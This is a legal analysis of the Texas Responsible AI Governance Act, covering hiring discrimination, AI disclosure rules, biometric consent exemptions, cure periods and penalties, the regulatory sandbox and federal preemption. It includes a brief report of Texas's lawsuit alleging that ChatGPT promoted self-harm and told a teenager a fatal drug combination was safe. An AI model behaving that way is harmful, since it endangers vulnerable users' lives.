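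Colorado's 2024 act imposed similar duties, but lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 189, on May 14, 2026, after it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

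The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) expressly counts job applicants as consumers. Ogletree Deakins, another employment law firm, notes that this closes a gap left by Colorado's privacy law, which generally excludes people acting in an employment context. In the example, the employer would have to tell all 200 applicants that it uses the program. Within 30 days of rejecting the other 110, it would have to explain the program's role to them. They could correct false personal data and ask for a review by a trained person with the power to overturn the decision, though only where that is "commercially reasonable".

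SB 189 drops the impact assessment, so, like TRAIGA, it does not require the employer to look for the gap. If the women sued under existing discrimination law, the court would divide fault between the employer and the developer. Neither could use a contract to shift to the other liability for its own discriminatory conduct, unless the employer used the program in a way the developer did not intend.

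Colorado's draft rules of October 2026 kept the January 1, 2027 start date. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1 as the deadline.

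The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. The developer must manage risks, examine its training data for bias, document the system and certify it before sale. The employer must tell applicants about the system and assign people to oversee it. A gap of this size could also be indirect discrimination under EU equality law, unless the employer justified it. These duties under the act were originally set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

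Since TRAIGA passed, Colorado has moved toward Texas's approach by also leaving discrimination to existing law. But rejected applicants in Colorado will get an explanation and a chance at human review, neither of which TRAIGA provides. K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) notes that private employers in Texas do not have to tell applicants or employees that they use AI.

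### Disclosure by agencies, doctors and perhaps businesses

A government agency that offers consumers an AI system to interact with must tell each of them, before or at the start of the interaction, that the system is AI, even if this is obvious. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and it may be a link to a separate web page. Unlike the notice HB 1709 would have required, it does not have to describe what the system decides or how.

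The health care rule is less clear about who must comply. If AI is used "in relation to" a health care service or treatment, the provider must give the patient "the disclosure under Subsection (b)" by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The stronger reading is that this covers private providers as well as public ones, because the rule refers to "the provider" without limitation and defines health care services as those of any licensed professional. But Subsection (b) is the rule for government agencies, so a private clinic could argue that the health care rule only adjusts the timing for public providers.

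The content of the notice also fits medicine poorly. Subsection (b) requires a statement that the person is interacting with an AI system, but a patient whose radiologist uses AI to read a scan never interacts with it. A cautious clinic would tell patients that it uses AI. Another Texas law from 2025, SB 1188, already requires health care practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

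Representative Suleman Lalani, a Democrat who co-authored HB 149 according to Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority*, wants to extend the agency rule to business. His HB 914, filed for the 2027 session, would require businesses that offer consumers AI systems, such as customer service chatbots, to identify the systems as AI before or when the interaction begins. 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI* reports that the bill would take effect on September 1, 2027. The bill might not cover a job applicant interviewed by a chatbot unless it also changes the definition of "consumer".

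### Face scans, voiceprints and AI training

Texas has long required companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. These identifiers are fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and records of hand or face geometry. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle a case under this law. HB 149 made four main changes to the law.

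A company cannot assume you consented to a face scan just because a photo of you is online, such as one a friend posted. It may be able to treat the photo as consent if you made it public yourself.

Second, companies may use biometric identifiers to develop and train AI without following the consent law, unless they use or deploy a system to identify specific individuals. For example, a company could collect a million faces to train a program that estimates age, but it would lose the exemption if it used the same faces to build a search engine that names strangers.

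Third, if a company captures an identifier for training and later uses it for a commercial purpose that is not exempt, the law's penalties and its rules on possession and destruction apply. The law does not specify whether the company must then get the consent it did not get earlier.

Fourth, HB 149 added an exemption that considerably weakens these protections. It covers AI systems for preventing, detecting or investigating fraud, harassment, security incidents or "any other illegal activity". A store using face recognition to spot known shoplifters could probably rely on it, even though the system's purpose is to identify individuals.

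Any violation of the biometric law now also counts as a violation of TRAIGA. Private companies can therefore break TRAIGA by mishandling biometric data, even though its own ban on biometric identification applies only to government.

### Does the law ban anything new?

Lawyers for employers soon noted that the enacted text requires little of private companies. K&L Gates called their obligations "much more limited" than those in the original bill. Before Abbott signed HB 149, Fisher Phillips pointed out that Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination, and concluded that the bill merely clarified that using AI does not exempt anyone from that rule.

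Fisher Phillips is largely right about employers, since TRAIGA's discrimination ban covers only conduct that another law already forbids. But TRAIGA also applies directly to software developers, who are harder to sue under Title VII because it regulates employers, employment agencies and unions. In 2024 a federal judge in California did let a case proceed against the software company Workday, on the theory that it had acted as an agent for employers. Under TRAIGA, Texas could sue a developer that built a hiring program to reject older applicants, and it would not have to prove that the developer was anyone's agent.

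The same reply applies to sexual deepfakes, because the state can pursue the maker of a tool as well as the person who produces an illegal image. But since the law requires sole intent, the state will succeed only against makers with no plausible lawful purpose.

In his signing message, Abbott said he signed the act because it was uncertain whether Congress would stop states from enforcing AI laws, and he did not defend any of the prohibitions (Texas Office of the Governor, 2025).

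## Enforcement, the sandbox, the council and federal preemption

The attorney general must complete several steps before suing under TRAIGA. A company has two months to fix a violation, and several defenses if it doesn't. No TRAIGA lawsuit seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

### From a complaint to a penalty

A case starts when a consumer files a complaint on the attorney general's website. He may then send the company a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The Texas Legislature let him ask for:

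- high-level descriptions of the system's purpose, inputs and outputs
- the type of data used to train it
- performance metrics and known limitations
- the company's safeguards and its monitoring after release
- any other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation

The last item probably matters most, because evidence of intent is more likely to turn up in managers' emails than in a high-level description of software. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, thought the law limited Texas to punishing a few intentional harms but expanded its power to investigate. That power is also limited, since TRAIGA provides for demands only to a person named in a complaint.

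If the attorney general concludes that a company has broken the law, he must notify it in writing, identify the provisions it violated and then wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue at all if the company fixes the violation in that time and gives him a written statement that it has done so, documented the fix and made any necessary changes to its internal policies.

A cure period makes the most sense for accidents, but most TRAIGA violations are deliberate. An employer that set its hiring program to reject women could change the setting on day 59 and perhaps owe the state nothing. The law does not define a cure, so it is unclear whether the employer would also have to reconsider the women it already rejected. The 60-day wait applies in emergencies too. If a company released a chatbot designed to encourage suicide, the attorney general would have to rely on other laws to get a quick injunction.

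If the company does not cure the violation, the attorney general can sue for an injunction, legal costs and these penalties:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or a breach of the company's written statement | $10,000–$12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000–$200,000 each |
| Continued | $2,000–$40,000 per day |

The fine of $80,000 to $200,000 applies only to violations that a court finds uncurable, not to any company that misses the 60-day deadline, as IAPP reported. For a curable violation, the daily penalties could add up to much more than the basic one. A violation that continued for 90 days would cost between $180,000 and $3.6 million in daily penalties. The attorney general cannot collect any penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

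A state agency that licenses a violator may suspend or revoke the license, or impose a further penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended the sanction. This could be serious for a doctor or a mortgage lender, but a software company usually has no state license.

### What the defenses require

Lawyers often advise companies to follow the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The statute gives every defendant a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, whether or not it follows the framework, but the presumption is worth little without a duty of reasonable care. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, misread the statute as giving the presumption on the condition that companies substantially comply with the framework or discover violations through testing.

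A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing, or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

If a contractor secretly builds age discrimination into a company's hiring program and the company's testers find it, the company has a defense even if it doesn't follow the NIST framework. A company that follows the framework closely but never notices the problem can't use this defense. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* describes a safe harbor for companies that find violations through their own efforts. That is closer to the statute's text, although a tip from an outsider also qualifies.

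The defense is also more generous than the one in Colorado's 2024 act, which covered only companies that had fixed the violation and followed a recognized framework. The Texas version does not mention fixing the violation. If a company found the discrimination and kept the program running, a court might still decide that it had committed a new, intentional violation. Under a literal reading, even the attorney general's notice could count as "feedback", but courts would probably reject a reading that left almost nobody liable.

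A separate defense applies when another person uses the defendant's system in a prohibited way. For example, it would protect the developer of a general-purpose chatbot if a customer turned the chatbot into a tool for encouraging crime.

### The insurer and the 5,000 homeowners

Capriglione has described the penalties as potentially much larger. He told IAPP in June 2025 that the law allows a penalty for each violation, and he gave the example of an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denies coverage to 5,000 homeowners. The insurer, he said, could be liable for every denial. On that basis, the basic penalties would be:

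Curable: 5,000 × $10,000 to $12,000 = $50 million to $60 million

Uncurable: 5,000 × $80,000 to $200,000 = $400 million to $1 billion

The statute does not specify whether to count violations by person. Capriglione compared the act to Illinois's biometric privacy law before a 2024 amendment, when a company could owe damages for every scan. But the Illinois law forbids collecting a person's biometric data without consent, which a company does again with each scan. TRAIGA forbids developing or deploying a system for a harmful purpose, and an insurer might deploy its tool only once. The daily penalty also suggests that lawmakers had in mind a single violation lasting for some time. However, courts must construe the act broadly, and the state could argue that each denial is a separate use of the system. The single-violation reading seems stronger, and it would limit the basic penalty to $200,000.

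A bigger problem with his example is that a wrong denial is not necessarily intentional. A tool that misjudges the condition of people's roofs does not violate any of TRAIGA's prohibitions. Even an insurer that meant to discriminate would normally be exempt from the discrimination ban when selling insurance, and the chapter gives no agency except the Department of Insurance any authority over the insurance business. TRAIGA would therefore probably impose no penalty in Capriglione's example, and the homeowners would have to rely on insurance law.

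The example would work better with a tenant-screening company that deliberately rejected 5,000 applicants because of their race. That company would have no industry exemption, so how courts count violations would matter a great deal. It could still avoid a lawsuit by curing the problem within 60 days. Capriglione told IAPP that businesses would avoid penalties "as long as they fix the problem."

### Enforcement in 2026

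Driscoll found in June 2026 that Texas had not sued anyone or collected any penalties under TRAIGA in the law's first five months. The attorney general may still have sent demands or notices, which he does not have to publish. A company that received a notice and cured the violation might never appear in a public record.

The legislature gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026, eight months after the law took effect, to put the complaint system online. A June 2026 copy of the attorney general's complaint page directed people with AI complaints to an existing privacy form. That may satisfy the law, although the instructions ask for the name of a business or individual, which is awkward for someone complaining about a city or state agency. SB 1964, a separate 2025 law in the *Texas Statutes*, requires a web page for complaints about AI systems that allegedly violate constitutional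 rights or cause other unlawful harm.

Attorney General Ken Paxton was meanwhile suing technology companies under older laws, mainly the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), which covers misleading business practices. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) reports that within a few days in May he sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the DTPA and opened an investigation into Meta's AI glasses. He had already used the act in 2024 to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI tools to hospitals. The settlement required the company to disclose how it measured its product's accuracy and to tell customers about known limitations. TRAIGA does not require private companies to do either.

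On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) reports that the petition has two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act, a Texas law on children's online safety. Neither count is under TRAIGA, but the subject is close to TRAIGA's ban on AI that encourages people to harm themselves or others. The state alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm, told a Texas teenager that a fatal combination of drugs was safe, and answered questions from a student before a mass shooting in Florida.

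Texas probably left TRAIGA out of its suit because of the intent standard. The state would have had to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage suicide or violence, whereas under the DTPA it can argue that OpenAI called the product safe when it wasn't. TRAIGA would also have required 60 days' notice and let OpenAI avoid the suit by fixing the problem. The DTPA case is easier to make, but the state can seek at most $10,000 per violation, which is TRAIGA's minimum for a curable violation.

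Paxton wants remedies that go well beyond TRAIGA, and even beyond HB 1709. He asked the court to bar minors in Texas from ChatGPT and to block new OpenAI models there until a court-approved evaluator has reviewed their safeguards. OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and wants rules "that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company" (*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, 2026).

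Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) noted that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign, and that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with Musk's chatbot, Grok. California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Politics may have played a part in Texas's inaction, but TRAIGA would also have been hard to use against Grok, because the law's deepfake ban applies only when producing such material is the sole intent.

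### The regulatory sandbox

TRAIGA also created a regulatory sandbox, where a company can test an AI system for a limited time without a license or registration that Texas would otherwise require. For example, a startup might test a program that gives medical or financial advice before regulators have decided how to license such programs.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) puts the Department of Information Resources in charge of the sandbox. A company that wants to test an AI system there needs approval from the department and from any agency that would normally regulate it. Its application must describe the system, assess the likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how the company would limit harm, and prove compliance with federal AI rules. A test can last up to 36 months, or longer if the department finds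 good cause.

During the test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived. In return, the company reports every three months on the system's performance, its risks and feedback from users. The department keeps trade secrets confidential but must tell the legislature each year how many companies are taking part, how the systems performed and which laws it recommends changing. Agencies and the Texas AI Council can recommend removing a company from the sandbox if its system poses an undue risk.

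Texas cannot waive federal law or TRAIGA's own prohibitions and disclosure rules for sandbox participants. The sandbox also protects them only from punishment by the state, so a patient injured during a test could probably still sue for negligence. IAPP therefore overstated the protection when it described the sandbox as a way to test models "without fear of violating the law".

The sandbox offers little to most AI developers because TRAIGA requires little of them. It is mainly useful to companies in licensed fields such as medicine and finance. The Texas Lawbook reported in 2026 that details of the program were not yet available, and Driscoll found that Texas had announced no participants by June.

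### The Texas AI Council and unfunded duties

The Texas AI Council has seven members, all from the public. The governor appoints three and picks the chair, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. Members serve staggered four-year terms and must be Texas residents with expertise in a field such as AI, privacy, ethics or public policy.

The council looks for risks and for rules worth repealing. It must study how Texas regulates AI, identify laws that impede innovation, and recommend ways for agencies to use AI more efficiently. It must also examine whether technology companies have undue influence over regulation and whether they use AI to censor users or competitors. The censorship review is a much weaker version of the ban on political censorship that lawmakers cut from HB 149. The council must also train state agencies and local governments to use AI.

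One of the council's stated purposes is to "ensure" that AI systems in Texas are ethical and developed in the public's best interest. It has no means of doing so, since it cannot adopt binding rules or guidance, or override an agency. It had issued no guidance by June 2026, according to Driscoll.

The act lets agencies postpone duties that the legislature has not funded, which may justify some delays. This could apply to the sandbox and to the notices telling people they are dealing with an AI. It should not affect the ban on social scoring, because agencies can comply without taking any action. An agency that postpones a duty must say so in its next two-year budget request and estimate the cost, so lawmakers should be able to see in 2027 which duties agencies have postponed.

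The act also added AI to the state's routine checks on its agencies. The Department of Information Resources must collect each agency's evaluation of its use of AI, and the commission that periodically reviews whether an agency should continue to exist must consider how that agency uses and oversees AI. These checks continue some of the work of HB 2060's one-time inventory.

### Federal preemption

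In May 2025, while HB 149 was in the Texas Senate, Republicans in the US House added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to their budget bill. Capriglione told IAPP that the proposals were too vague and too restrictive, and predicted "thousands of court cases". He worried that the wording could stop cities from approving data centers, which seems unlikely because the measure was aimed at laws that restrict AI systems. His doubt that Congress would soon replace the states' protections with its own was better founded.

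Abbott promised in his signing message that if the moratorium became law, he would tell executive agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect federal funding. Texans elect their attorney general separately, so Abbott probably could not have ordered the attorney general to stop enforcing the act. The question did not arise, because the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, nine days after Abbott signed the act.

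In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Texas Lawbook described the order as preempting "onerous and excessive" state rules and said it cast some doubt on TRAIGA's future. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

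The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law, since Colorado's SB 189 was still on schedule in late November.

Driscoll argues that TRAIGA's design will help it outlast stricter laws. He says the task force targets laws that require companies to test for bias or alter truthful outputs, and that TRAIGA requires neither. His argument is reasonable for lawsuits, and it fits the Justice Department's decision to join the case against Colorado's 2024 act. Several of TRAIGA's provisions, including the ban on chatbots that pose as children and the limits on government, also fit the exceptions in the order.

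The design would be much less useful against Congress. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told IAPP that the 2025 moratorium was so broad that no version of the Texas bill could survive it. A similar law today could block TRAIGA's restrictions on private companies, even if they are modest. It might affect the OpenAI suit less, because the House's 2025 proposal exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable products, and the DTPA applies to every industry.

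TRAIGA's light requirements for companies are also a drawback, though they leave the Justice Department little to challenge in court.

### A new attorney general and governor

In November 2026 Texans elected two Democrats to offices with power over the law, state senator Nathan Johnson as attorney general and state representative Gina Hinojosa as governor. Both take office in January 2027. Johnson, like every other senator, voted for HB 149.

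He will decide whether anyone faces a TRAIGA lawsuit, and his first cases could lead courts to rule on what counts as a cure and whether rejecting 5,000 people amounts to 5,000 violations. He will also inherit the OpenAI suit, which he can continue, settle or drop. He could try to add a TRAIGA claim to it after giving 60 days' notice. But he will have the same reasons as Paxton to prefer the DTPA, unless he finds evidence that a company meant to cause harm.

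Hinojosa will fill the governor's three seats on the council as their terms end, and can sign or veto any changes to TRAIGA that the legislature passes. She can also decide whether to keep Abbott's policy of putting federal funding first if Congress overrides state AI laws.
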